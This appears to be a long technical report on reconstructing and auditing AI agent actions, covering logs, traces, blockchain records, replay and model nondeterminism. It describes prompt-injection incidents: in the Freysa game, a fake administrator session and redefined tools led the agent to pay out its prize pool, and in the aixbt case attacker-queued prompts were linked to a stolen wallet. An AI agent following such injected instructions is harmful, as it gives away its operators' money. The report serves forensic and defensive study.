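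Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, exports traces only if the user turns this on, and even then removes prompts and tool arguments by default. It does export whether a user or an automatic rule approved each tool call, which helps show how the call was authorised. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, reports that OpenAI's Codex, another widely used agent, also leaves exporting off by default. These settings don't affect the transcripts that Claude Code saves on the user's own machine. A company may therefore have a central record of which tools ran while the details are on an employee's laptop.

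Many tracing tools also keep only a sample of runs. According to Akka's guide, sampling is fine for measuring speed but a poor choice for audits. If a company keeps a random 1% of its traces, there is a 99% chance that the trace of any particular refund is missing.

OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). In late August, it still classed them as in development and had made no official release from the new repository (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). An auditor comparing traces from different months may find different field names for the same thing.

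Agent runs are harder to check when logs omit approvals and times. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) fed existing logs of agent runs to a program that checks rules about the order of events, such as requiring an approval before a payment. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia report that the program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it could not tell whether anyone had approved the action.

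### What studies of trading agents record

In a survey of trading agents published in November 2026, Ren and colleagues asked what a bank or fund would need to record so that someone other than the agent could reconstruct a trade, then checked which of those things existing studies record.

They explain their list with an invented case. On Day 1 a trading agent receives an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's stock and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders another 1,000 on Day 5. On Day 9 a loss prompts a review. The table gives their ten signals, from most to least commonly recorded.

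| Signal | What it would show in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's stated reason for buying on Day 3, and its claim to be 90% sure |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, the feed it came from and when it arrived |
| Model version and configuration | The model and prompt behind each of the two orders |
| Messages between agents | An analyst agent passing the belief about Nvidia to a trader agent |
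| Evaluation over time | That the agent's earlier calls at 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time |
| State and memory | When the agent stored the belief, and that it read it again on Days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | The belief and the trading-limit check behind the Day 5 order |
| Human intervention | Who approved the Day 5 order |
| External records | A broker's statement of 2,800 shares where the agent's own books have 3,000 |
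| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent would still buy on Day 5 without the headline |

Ren and colleagues also rank evidence by how independent it is of the agent. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence rank lowest. Above them are internal records such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory, then tests that run the agent again, then inspection of the model's internal workings. Outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement or a blockchain, ranks highest. However detailed a log is, they treat it as no better than the agent's own statements if the firm stores it where the agent can rewrite it.

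A highly ranked record can still explain little. The broker's statement, like the bank statement in the refund example, contains nothing about why the agent acted, so an investigator also needs the lower-ranked internal records.

Under the survey's test, reconstructing a single decision requires five of these signals: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. None of the reviewed studies records more than three. Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrency with real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the links from orders to intent. A design called *Authority-Inference Separation* kept those links, the approvals and the version of the trading policy, but not the agent's reasoning.

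This finding covers published research, and trading firms may keep better records than academics. The counts are also provisional because one person made them all, often from study summaries instead of full papers. But the gap is wide enough that a few corrections would probably not close it.

The five-part test may even be too easy, because it omits state and memory. A study could pass it and still lack the stored belief that connects the Day 1 headline to the Day 5 order. The missing memory write in the refund example is the same kind of gap. Ren and colleagues do include the belief in the full record they propose for the Day 5 order.

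### Recording every transfer between stores

Shah and Kathrotia divide what an agent system holds into four stores: the working context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment. They propose that the harness record every transfer between stores, because most of the losses described above happen during these transfers.

They list eight kinds. Information enters the context when a tool returns a result and when the harness assembles the input for a step. Compaction shortens the context. The agent writes to long-term memory, and the harness later merges the stored entries. An action changes the environment, a rollback restores an earlier state, and a delegation passes work to a sub-agent.

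Each record would contain the time, the part of the system that acted, the approval it relied on and how often the agent had already used that approval. It would also hold hashes of the inputs and outputs, with labels for where the content came from and how far to trust it. Compaction records would list which of the user's constraints the summary kept and which it dropped, so an investigator could see at once that the manager's rule about refund cards was missing. In the six-event example, the memory write would have its own record.

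The harness, not the model, writes these records and keeps them where the agent cannot change them. Most checks are simple comparisons, such as matching the hash of a policy file. But checking whether a summary has preserved an instruction in different words takes another model call, which can be wrong.

Shah and Kathrotia implemented the design in software and tested it on 240 simulated multi-step runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. The faults included a dropped constraint, an approval reused after a rollback and a sub-agent exceeding its permissions. The full transfer records revealed 98.3% of the faults and led to the exact step in the same share of cases. A trace modelled on OpenTelemetry's conventions revealed 23.3% and led to the right step in 10.8%, and it produced false alarms on 35% of the faultless runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7%. Removing the fields that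 link each piece of content to its source from the full records reduced the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%.

The comparison favours Shah and Kathrotia's design because they chose faults that occur at the transfers their records cover. It is good evidence that an investigator cannot find a dropped constraint in a log with no field for constraints, but it does not measure how often such faults occur in real use. Shah and Kathrotia say that live systems still need testing.

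Storage space and write time are unlikely to be obstacles to logging text. The records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand transfers, and each typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. The full text of messages and documents needs additional, separate storage, and screenshots can bring the total for a long run to gigabytes.

The design also assumes that everything passes through the harness. If an agent writes a script that sends its own requests over the internet, the harness records that it ran but may not record what the script sent. Shah and Kathrotia leave such side channels as an open problem.

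## What a blockchain history shows about an agent

If an agent's script sends a payment over a public blockchain, the network records it even if the harness does not. But that record covers only a small part of what the agent did.

### The fields of a transaction

Suppose the refund agent pays the $60 on Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs called smart contracts. The shop pays in digital dollars, tokens worth $1 each, and a smart contract records how many each owner has. The harness fills in a transaction, signs it with the shop's private key and sends it to the network.

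| Field | Content for the $60 refund | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 41 | The shop's account had sent 41 transactions before this one. |
| Recipient | The address of the token's contract | The shop called this program. The customer's address is in the call data. |
| Amount | 0 | The transaction moved no ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency. |
| Call data | The code a9059cbb, the customer's address and the number 60,000,000 | The shop asked the contract to transfer 60 million millionths of a dollar to the customer. |
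| Signature | Numbers computed from the other fields and the private key | Someone with the key signed exactly these fields. |
| Block time | The timestamp of the block containing the transaction | The network included the payment at this time. The agent decided on it earlier. |

The sender's address isn't in the table because nodes, the computers that maintain the chain, calculate it from the signature. Someone who looked only at the recipient and the amount would see a zero-value transfer to a contract.

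The code at the start of the call data selects one of the contract's functions. It is the first four bytes of a hash of the function's name and argument types, according to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of systems that connect agents to blockchains. Many contracts use the same transfer function, so its code is easy to recognise, but others are obscure. The transaction website 3xpl lists a call from June 2025 on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, whose data consists of the code f59dfdfb and the number 335,104. Without the contract's source code, an investigator can't tell whether that number is a price, a quantity or an identifier. The listing also doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the call.

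Ethereum gives each account's transactions a number, called a nonce, that starts at zero. It accepts them only in order, so a gap in an auditor's records would reveal a missing transaction. The Base call has nonce 3, which makes it the account's fourth transaction.

Contracts also emit events, short log entries about what happened during the call. For the refund, the token contract would emit an event with the shop's address, the customer's address and the amount. Investigators usually start from events because they are easier to search than call data.

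### Recomputing the ledger

A blockchain's ledger changes by the same kind of rule as an agent's event journal:

ledger after transaction t = f(ledger before transaction t, transaction t)

If the shop has 500 digital dollars and the customer has 20, a refund of 60 leaves them with 440 and 80. Suppose the agent then tries to send 500. The contract rejects the transfer because the shop's balance is too small, so the balances don't change. The failed attempt still appears in the block, and the shop still pays a fee for it. Anyone who has the starting ledger and every later transaction can apply the update rule f to each transaction in order and get the same balances.

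This works better than replaying an agent's journal because the ledger can change only through f. A contract cannot look up a web page while it runs. If it needs an outside price, a service called an oracle must first put that price on the chain, which makes it part of the history. The rules that make up f are public, and nodes keep the old versions to process old blocks. Each Ethereum block also includes a hash of the resulting state, so comparing hashes immediately reveals a mistake in the recomputation. However, the network can still replace the newest blocks until they become final, which normally takes about a quarter of an hour.

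*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) uses this property to describe 10,000 registered agents as of one block, about ten weeks after they were registered. Liu checked the event logs against block headers and transaction receipts and found no inconsistencies. Any other node with the same historical data should return identical results.

Recomputation replays the ledger without rerunning the agent. The signed refund is an input to f, so the customer receives $60 every time, even if the model would have chosen differently on a second run. Repeating the calculation therefore gives an investigator no evidence about why the agent paid the refund or how likely it was to do so.

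### Which stages leave a trace

Algithami divides an agent's action on a blockchain into six stages. The table compares them with what the chain ordinarily records.

| Stage | What the agent system does | On-chain trace |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads balances, prices, messages and news | None. Reading the chain does not create a transaction. |
| Reason | Interprets what it has read | None |
| Plan | Chooses an action and prepares it | The final version only, and only if the agent submits it |
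| Authorise | Checks the action against limits or asks a person | None if the harness does the checking. A wallet that is itself a smart contract can leave a trace. |
| Execute | Signs the transaction and submits it | The complete transaction |
| Verify | Checks the result and reacts to it | The result, but not whether the agent checked it |

Investigators can easily misjudge the first stage. As with Lobstar Wilde, they can look up the account's true balance at any past block, but not the figure the agent received. Agents usually read the chain through someone else's server, and Algithami warns that an attacker can compromise the server or supply false data. The server may also have been a few blocks behind.

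Blocked actions are also missing from a blockchain history. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca et al., 2025) places an agent's planning, memory and safety checks in a software layer above the blockchain. One of its examples, the agent framework ElizaOS, scores the risk of a proposed operation and stops it if the score is too poor. A stopped payment never reaches the network, so an auditor who wants to know how often these checks work needs the framework's own logs.

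The authorisation stage varies most between systems. If an employee clicks "approve" in the shop's software, the chain doesn't record the click. But the shop could keep its money in a smart contract that requires two signatures for any refund above $100, which would put both signatures on the chain. Algithami also proposes a standard Policy Decision Record, which would document how a system had checked an action against its rules.

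For the execution stage, the chain can sometimes show that a bad result was not the agent's fault. Transactions often wait in a public queue before a block includes them. Other traders can see an agent's purchase there, buy the same token first to push up the price, and sell it right after the agent buys. The purchase might look careless from the agent's log alone, but the order of transactions within the block would show the trades on either side of it.

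*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what market participants need to know once an agent can pay: who authorised the action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent selected, whether the service was delivered and how someone could reconstruct the action later. An ordinary token transfer shows only the counterparty, identified by an address rather than a name.

### What a signature proves about the signer

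Algithami calls a private key a "bearer asset" because whoever has it can spend the money. The network checks that the signature matches the account, but it cannot check who or what produced the signature. The transaction can be identical whether the refund agent misread an order, an attacker planted instructions in the ticket, or the shop's owner sent the money by hand.

Even a person who signs deliberately may not know what they are signing. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. According to *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), they manipulated the interface of an outside company's wallet software so that Bybit's legitimate signers approved malicious transactions. The signatures were valid and the blockchain worked as designed.

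The account that submits a transaction may not belong to the agent. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting contest for AI agents, each agent signs a message on its own computer, and a separate service called a relayer submits it and pays the fee. The contract checks the signature inside the message and credits the agent that signed it. An investigator who looked only at the transaction's sender would attribute every forecast to the relayer.

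Operators can narrow down the source of a payment by giving the agent its own key, with a spending limit, and keeping the owner's key elsewhere. A payment signed with the agent's key then probably came from the agent's system, though it could still result from a mistake, a manipulated model or an intruder on the server.

### The aixbt theft

In March 2025, aixbt, an agent that posted commentary on cryptocurrency markets, lost about $100,000 from a wallet it used to build model portfolios. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* dates the break-in to 2:00 am UTC on 18 March and puts the loss at 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), published the same day, and the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) both round this to 55 ETH and $100,000.

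Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* also reports a loss of 55.5 ETH, but says the agent's account seemed to claim a loss of only 30 ETH. A blockchain can settle this kind of dispute because anyone can look up how much left the wallet.

The cause of the transfer is harder to establish. The agent's account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". Its maintainer, who posts as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the agent and said a hacker had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies. According to The Block, the attacker appeared to have coaxed the agent through social media posts and also gained control of part of its operations.

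The maintainer's version doesn't settle whether the model decided to send the money. The AI Incident Database describes the two queued items as prompts, not replies. If they were prompts, the model read the attacker's text and then chose to send it, so the operator would need to find out why the model followed the attacker's instructions as well as secure the dashboard. If they were finished replies, the surrounding software may have carried them out without any decision by the model, in which case the model had no part in the loss.

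The wallet's key would have signed the same 55.5 ETH transfer in either case, and also if a stranger had persuaded the agent in public or an insider had taken the money. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need the dashboard's login records, the contents of the queue and the context of any model call before the transfer. The Block noted that no detailed technical breakdown was available yet. The team had also moved to new servers and replaced its keys, which was sensible for security but could destroy evidence if nobody copied the old machines first.

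The maintainer had a reason to prefer the dashboard explanation, because a stolen password is less damaging to an AI product than a model that strangers can persuade to give away its money. The project's token fell by more than 21% that day. A break-in is still entirely plausible, but outsiders have to rely mainly on the maintainer's account, which they can't verify from the transfer itself.

### Freysa

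The agent Freysa was much easier to investigate because its developers built it as a public game. Players paid to send it messages, and it controlled a pool of money that it was instructed never to release. According to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* (2024), 195 people had sent 482 messages by the time someone won in November 2024. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) gives the prize as $47,316.05.

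The winning player sent a message that pretended to end the session and start a new one on an administrator's terminal. In the same message, the player redefined Freysa's two tools, describing approveTransfer, which paid out the prize, as the tool for accepting incoming money and rejectTransfer as the tool for outgoing money. Finally, the player offered to contribute $100 to the treasury. Freysa called approveTransfer and paid out the prize pool.

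Someone looking only at the blockchain would find players paying fees in ETH on Base and the pool going to one of them. That pattern would fit a lottery just as well. The text of the messages, the model's answers and its choice of tool came from the game's website and the software behind it. Willison recovered what was probably the winning conversation by searching the site's source code. If the site had gone offline first, the payments would still be public, but the reason the pool was paid out might have been lost. An investigator could check whether the payments' call data included hashes of the messages, which would tie each payment to a particular text.

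The money is easier to reconstruct. The first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each message, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. For 482 messages, that rule gives total fees of about $53,000:

10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ 52,960

Seventy per cent of this is about $37,000. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code repository, reports a starting pool of $3,000, which brings the total to about $40,000. The reported prize is about $7,000 higher. Players paid in ETH, so a rise in its dollar price during the game could explain part of the difference. An investigator could replace this estimate with an exact total by adding up the payments on Base.

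Freysa's system prompt and code were public, so anyone could read the rule it broke and see what its tools actually did. Outsiders had far less for aixbt, but even Freysa's public files left out some of what the model was working from. SourcePulse says the repository does not specify the exact model or its configuration, and that the agent learned from all its earlier interactions. If the context included other players' messages, the winning conversation alone would be an incomplete record of that context. A reader can therefore see how the trick was meant to work but cannot be sure which parts of it made the model break the rule.

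### A public register of agents

A blockchain address does not identify the agent that uses it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes an Ethereum standard to fix this with three public registries: an identity registry, a reputation registry for client feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. To keep costs down, the standard puts only essential data on the chain and leaves the rest in ordinary files.

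Ethereum's revised draft *ERC-8004* represents each agent as a unique token with a number, an owner and a pointer to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other programs can contact it. Neither the token nor the file has to specify which model the agent runs or what instructions it has. According to the draft, registration cannot guarantee that the capabilities an agent advertises work or are harmless.

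*What is ERC-8004* (Singh, 2026) reports that the identity and reputation registries have been live since January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks. The developers withdrew the validation registry for further work, and it is not part of the official release. An owner can sell an agent's token, and the new owner takes over its reputation, so an investigator has to establish who owned the token on the day of the disputed action.

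Liu's dataset covers the first 10,000 registrations, all made within about eight hours on 29 January 2026. Of these, 7,856 had no pointer to a file. The other 2,144 had one, but Liu could retrieve a valid registration file, which describes the agent in a form a program can read, for only 72 of them. Most of the failed addresses returned an ordinary web page or an error page.

These figures probably understate how useful the register has become, because they come from its first day, when a few operators registered agents in bulk. Ten wallets owned just over half of the 10,000 agents, and one address, apparently an automated monitoring service, had submitted 645 of the 980 feedback entries.

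Where the owner keeps a registration file determines whether it can change or disappear without the chain recording it. Three of the 72 files were written into the pointer itself, so they last as long as the chain. Ten were on IPFS, a file-sharing network that derives each file's address from a hash of its contents. Changing one of these files would change its address, but the file could still disappear if everyone stopped storing it. The other 59 were on ordinary websites, where the owner can replace a file without touching the chain. The standard stores no hash of the registration file, so the pointer would look the same before and after. Two of the 59 had disappeared by the time Liu went back to archive them.

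Feedback has better protection, because the standard allows a reviewer to store a hash of a longer written review on the chain. The blockchain company QuickNode runs a site that compares the hash with the review file. It lists 25 reviews of agent 1380 on Base, all posted on 7 February 2026 from different addresses, each with a score of 100 and the label "hash mismatch". Someone may have edited the files later, or the reviewers may have submitted hashes that never matched them. An investigator would know not to rely on the files, but could not recover the originals from the hashes. So many perfect scores on one day would be suspicious even if the hashes had matched, since anyone can create new addresses for free.

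### How long the history lasts

Recomputing a ledger requires its full history, and many nodes no longer keep it. Since July 2025 the main Ethereum node programs have let operators delete transactions from before September 2022 to save disk space. Most nodes also discard old states. To find an account's balance on a particular day last year, an investigator has to recompute it or query an archive node, which keeps every past state.

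Base processes transactions on its own computers and posts compressed copies to Ethereum in temporary packages called blobs. Ethereum nodes have to keep a blob for only about 18 days, although its hash stays on the chain. Anyone investigating Freysa's payments today therefore needs a copy from someone who has kept Base's history. Solana, where Lobstar Wilde made its transfer, produces so much data that ordinary nodes typically keep only recent transactions, so investigators depend on a few archives for older ones.

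Most people rent access to an archive. Liu used one run by Alchemy, which also published Singh's guide. These services can close. Amazon's AWS Managed Blockchain will shut down on 29 September 2027, according to a notice in *Freysa*, a listing page where Alchemy invites Amazon's customers to switch.

Searching all the event logs would also have taken too long, so Liu looked for changes of ownership in only the first 100,000 of the 500,000 blocks in the study period. The dataset would therefore miss an agent sold in the later blocks, even though the sale was on the chain.

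A missing archive is a greater danger than a dishonest one, because an investigator who trusts a recent block can check an old block from any source by following the chain of hashes back. The hashes cannot recover a block that nobody kept. Saving the disputed transaction, its event logs and the relevant block headers early in an investigation avoids this problem and takes very little space.

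## Playing a run back and running the model again

Anyone can recompute a blockchain's ledger and get the same balances, but an agent's run includes a model that can answer the same request differently each time. Playback uses the model's recorded answers, so it usually succeeds but tests only the software. Re-execution queries the model again and often gives a different result even when the log is accurate.

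### Playback with agrepl

Mudasiru's tool agrepl, presented in a July 2026 paper, plays runs back by intercepting network traffic. When a user starts an agent through agrepl, the tool routes every request to a model or outside service through a proxy and saves the request and its answer to a file. To play the run back, agrepl restarts the agent with network access blocked. Each time the agent sends a request, agrepl computes a key from it, finds the recorded request with the same key and returns the stored answer.

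For the refund agent, the harness would build its first context and send it as before. The proxy would return the model's recorded call to the order lookup, then the recorded order, then the model's recorded payment call. When the harness tried to pay the customer, the proxy would return the old confirmation and no money would move. The GitHub page for agrepl describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", which is true of the model but not of the harness, because the harness runs again.

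Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays across five workloads. The median step took 98.3% less time because replay looks up the answer instead of waiting for a model.

The result shows that the surrounding code behaves the same way when it receives the same answers, which is useful for finding bugs. If the model asked for a $60 payment and a fault in the harness turned it into $600, a developer could reproduce the fault as often as needed. But even if the model had only a 2% chance of choosing to pay, playback would show the payment in all 250 replays. The number of workloads also matters more than the number of replays, since repeating the same lookup adds little evidence.

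### When a request has no match

Playback fails when the program sends a request that is not in the recording. In *The Log is the Agent*, the key for a model call is a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions, so changing a single character prevents a match. If a harness writes today's date into the system prompt, none of tomorrow's requests will match. A network proxy also does not capture local files, so a later edit to the agent's memory file could change the context and prevent a match.

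A failed match can show an investigator that the run depended on something the log left out. For example, if code reads the computer's clock, the permissive replay mode in *The Log is the Agent* passes it, while the strict mode fails and identifies the event responsible.

Identical requests cause a different problem. An agent may send the same request twice to check whether a payment has cleared, and get "pending" first and "paid" later. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, keeps such answers in order by matching each request on both its content and its position in the run.

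*Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying agents' actions, sorts what a run depends on into three classes. An investigator can repeat a calculation that always gives the same result, such as adding up a customer's refunds. Data that may change, such as the order record, requires a saved copy. If a random input was never logged, such as a reference number the harness generated at random, that part of the run cannot be replayed. The paper cautions that a faithful replay shows only that the run is internally consistent under the recorded context, and the outside world may have changed since.

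Investigators often want to know whether a different rule would have prevented a mistake. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a checkpoint that approves or blocks agents' actions, partly answers this by replaying only the approval decisions. If the shop lowered its limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $50, running last month's payment requests through the new rule would show that the $60 refund would have gone to a human. It would not show what the agent would have done next, because in the original run the model never received a message that the payment was on hold.

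*RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) compares policies by replaying recorded runs, and treats any change that needs an unrecorded model response as unsupported by playback. *Repair or Resample?* replays recorded answers up to a chosen step and then runs the model live. Everything after that step is a new run, so the model may answer differently for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

### Why the model's answer changes

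The most obvious reason a second run can differ from the first is random sampling. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a support agent chooses among four options, and two independent runs would choose the same one only about 47% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software then always takes the most probable token. The agent in the example would then always look up the order.

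Outputs can still differ at temperature zero because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's blog post from September 2025, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

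0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the upper line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of the huge number, so rounding removes it. In the lower line, the two huge numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

A language model performs many additions to compute each token's probability. Rounding in those additions usually shifts the probabilities too little to matter, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run with the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word.

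*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured these shifts in four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The paper suggests that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how susceptible an answer is to this variation. If a harness logged them, an investigator could identify the answers most likely to change without running the model again.

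Rounding makes results differ between runs only when the order of the additions changes. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, and got exactly the same result each time. The order changes because a server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can handle the sums for a different request. In a small one, several cores may share the sums for a single request to avoid sitting idle, then combine their partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The refund agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment, although none of their text reaches it.

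### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so the number of distinct answers can overstate how much the model's claims varied.

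The company then replaced the kernels, the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It changed attention, among other operations, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 at one moment and into a different number of groups at another. The new kernel always uses groups of 256 and puts the remaining 232 tokens in the last group. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

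Making the software deterministic slowed it down. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests, and the first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 62% longer than the standard software.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%. Each request to SGLang can also include a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so even text sampled at a higher temperature can repeat exactly.

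In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) object that this approach slows down every request in a batch even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In their test, a server handling 11 requests generated 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the total to 415.

LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast ordinary kernels, then checks them by recomputing them in groups of a fixed size, so that the additions always follow the same order. If the check produces a different token, LLM-42 keeps the token from the check, discards everything after it and continues from there. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. With LLM-42, the same server generated 911 tokens per second. Mismatches were rare, and even in the worst workload, with every request deterministic, they forced the system to recompute only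 11% of the tokens.

A shop that runs its own model could therefore turn determinism on for refunds and leave it off for ordinary chat, but it would have to do this before a dispute arises. If the original answer came from ordinary kernels, rerunning the model with deterministic software will produce the same answer each time, but that answer may differ from the original.

Batch-invariant kernels also don't guarantee the same result on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated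 the differences, but it takes more memory and computing time. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16-bit form and convert the numbers to 32-bit for each calculation.

### How small differences compound

Suppose each step of an agent's run repeats with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 steps repeat is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each step independently has a 99% chance of repeating, a 200-step run has about a 13% chance of repeating in full. For a 100-step run to have a 95% chance of repeating in full, each step would need about a 99.95% chance.

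In a real run, some steps are more repeatable than others. An agent may look up an order before refunding it practically every time, but a borderline decision about a damaged lamp may vary. The steps are also not independent, because a difference at one changes the context for every later step. Gond and colleagues observed this effect within single answers when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. In most cases, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but had almost nothing in common after it.

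An investigator can avoid the compounding by rerunning each step on its own, starting from the context recorded for that step. Under the same assumption, about 99 of the 100 steps would match, and a step that didn't would be a good place to look for a close decision. This works only if the harness saved the exact context for every step.

### Repeatability in financial agents

The first version of *Replayable Financial Agents* tested 12 models on simple tasks without tools, such as writing database queries. The tests covered 74 configurations, each run 8 to 24 times at temperature zero. For agents that use tools, the paper defines measures that compare later runs with the first. Decision determinism is the share of runs that reach the same final decision. Action determinism is the share that use the same tools in the same order, and signature determinism also requires the same arguments.

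In this paper, faithfulness is the share of claims in the agent's rationale that match the evidence it retrieved, so an answer that accurately repeats a false document can score perfectly. A program checks each claim by comparing its words, names and numbers with the evidence. The program's results agreed with human judgements on 89% of a sample of 100.

Most of the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters gave the same output every time, while a model with 120 billion did so only 9.7% of the time. The paper also reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness, which suggested that more consistent models relied more closely on their evidence.

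A revised version of the paper describes that correlation as an artefact of reconstructed and simulated data. Fresh measurements from 4,705 agent runs showed no detectable correlation (−0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31). The new analysis used accuracy instead of faithfulness because human annotation of so many answers would have cost too much, so the relationship between determinism and faithfulness is still unknown. The workshop abstract of *Replayable Financial Agents* still gives the old figure of 0.45.

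In one of the newer tests, agents had to escalate, investigate or dismiss each of 50 compliance alerts. The small model Qwen2.5 7B made the same decision about each alert in every run, but was right only 38% of the time. A program that dismissed every alert would have been just as consistent and right 50% of the time, because dismissal was the correct label for 25 of them. A much larger Claude Opus model was fully consistent on only 72% of the alerts but was right 69% of the time.

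*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, disclosed problems with the older records. When the harness couldn't parse a model's answer, it could substitute a default decision without logging the substitution, so some of the apparent consistency may have come from the harness. The logs also listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had omitted that setting. Some of Claude's inconsistency may therefore come from ordinary random sampling.

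For the follow-up in July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic financial cases, without specifying any sampling settings. The table shows the share of runs that matched the most common result for each case, averaged across cases.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
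| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude used the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem in all three runs. But in one run it searched the history of past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. The replay would look perfect to someone comparing only the decisions, even though the agent saw different evidence in one run.

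### Why a repeatable decision can still be wrong

An agent that repeats a decision may be repeating a mistake. In another of Khatchadourian's tests, the rule was to escalate any discrepancy of at least 1,000 cents. In all three runs, the small model Granite 4.1 found a discrepancy of 2,000 cents and chose to investigate instead.

In a larger test, Khatchadourian compared two automated judges that decide whether to allow an agent's action, block it or hold it for review. Each judge ruled three times on each of 108 banking situations, whose correct verdicts were fixed by written rules. The judge built on a general language model was correct 82.6% of the time, and its verdicts were consistent across runs 93.1% of the time. The other, which returned one of a fixed set of categories, was more consistent, at 98.7%, but correct only 54.5% of the time. It gave the same wrong verdict in all three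 runs for 46 situations.

Logs of repeated runs can also match because they all omit the same events. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of repeated runs, the agreement score remained perfect. If the harness never logs the refund agent's fraud check, a hundred runs can produce matching logs that all lack it.

### What re-execution requires

The table lists what an investigator needs to run a model again under the original conditions, and who usually has it when a vendor hosts the model.

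| Requirement | What can go wrong without it | Who has it for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers learned in training | Another version of the model may assign different probabilities to every token. | The vendor |
| Serving software, including its kernels | A different version may add numbers in a different order. | The vendor |
| Hardware | A different type or number of GPUs can change a close decision. | The vendor |
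| Settings, such as temperature, seed and number format | The software may sample differently or round more coarsely. | The customer has the request settings and the vendor has the rest. |
| Exact context | A missing instruction or altered character may change the answer. | The customer, apart from anything the vendor adds or encrypts |
| Frozen tool results | The agent may read today's prices or an updated order. | The customer, if the harness logged them |

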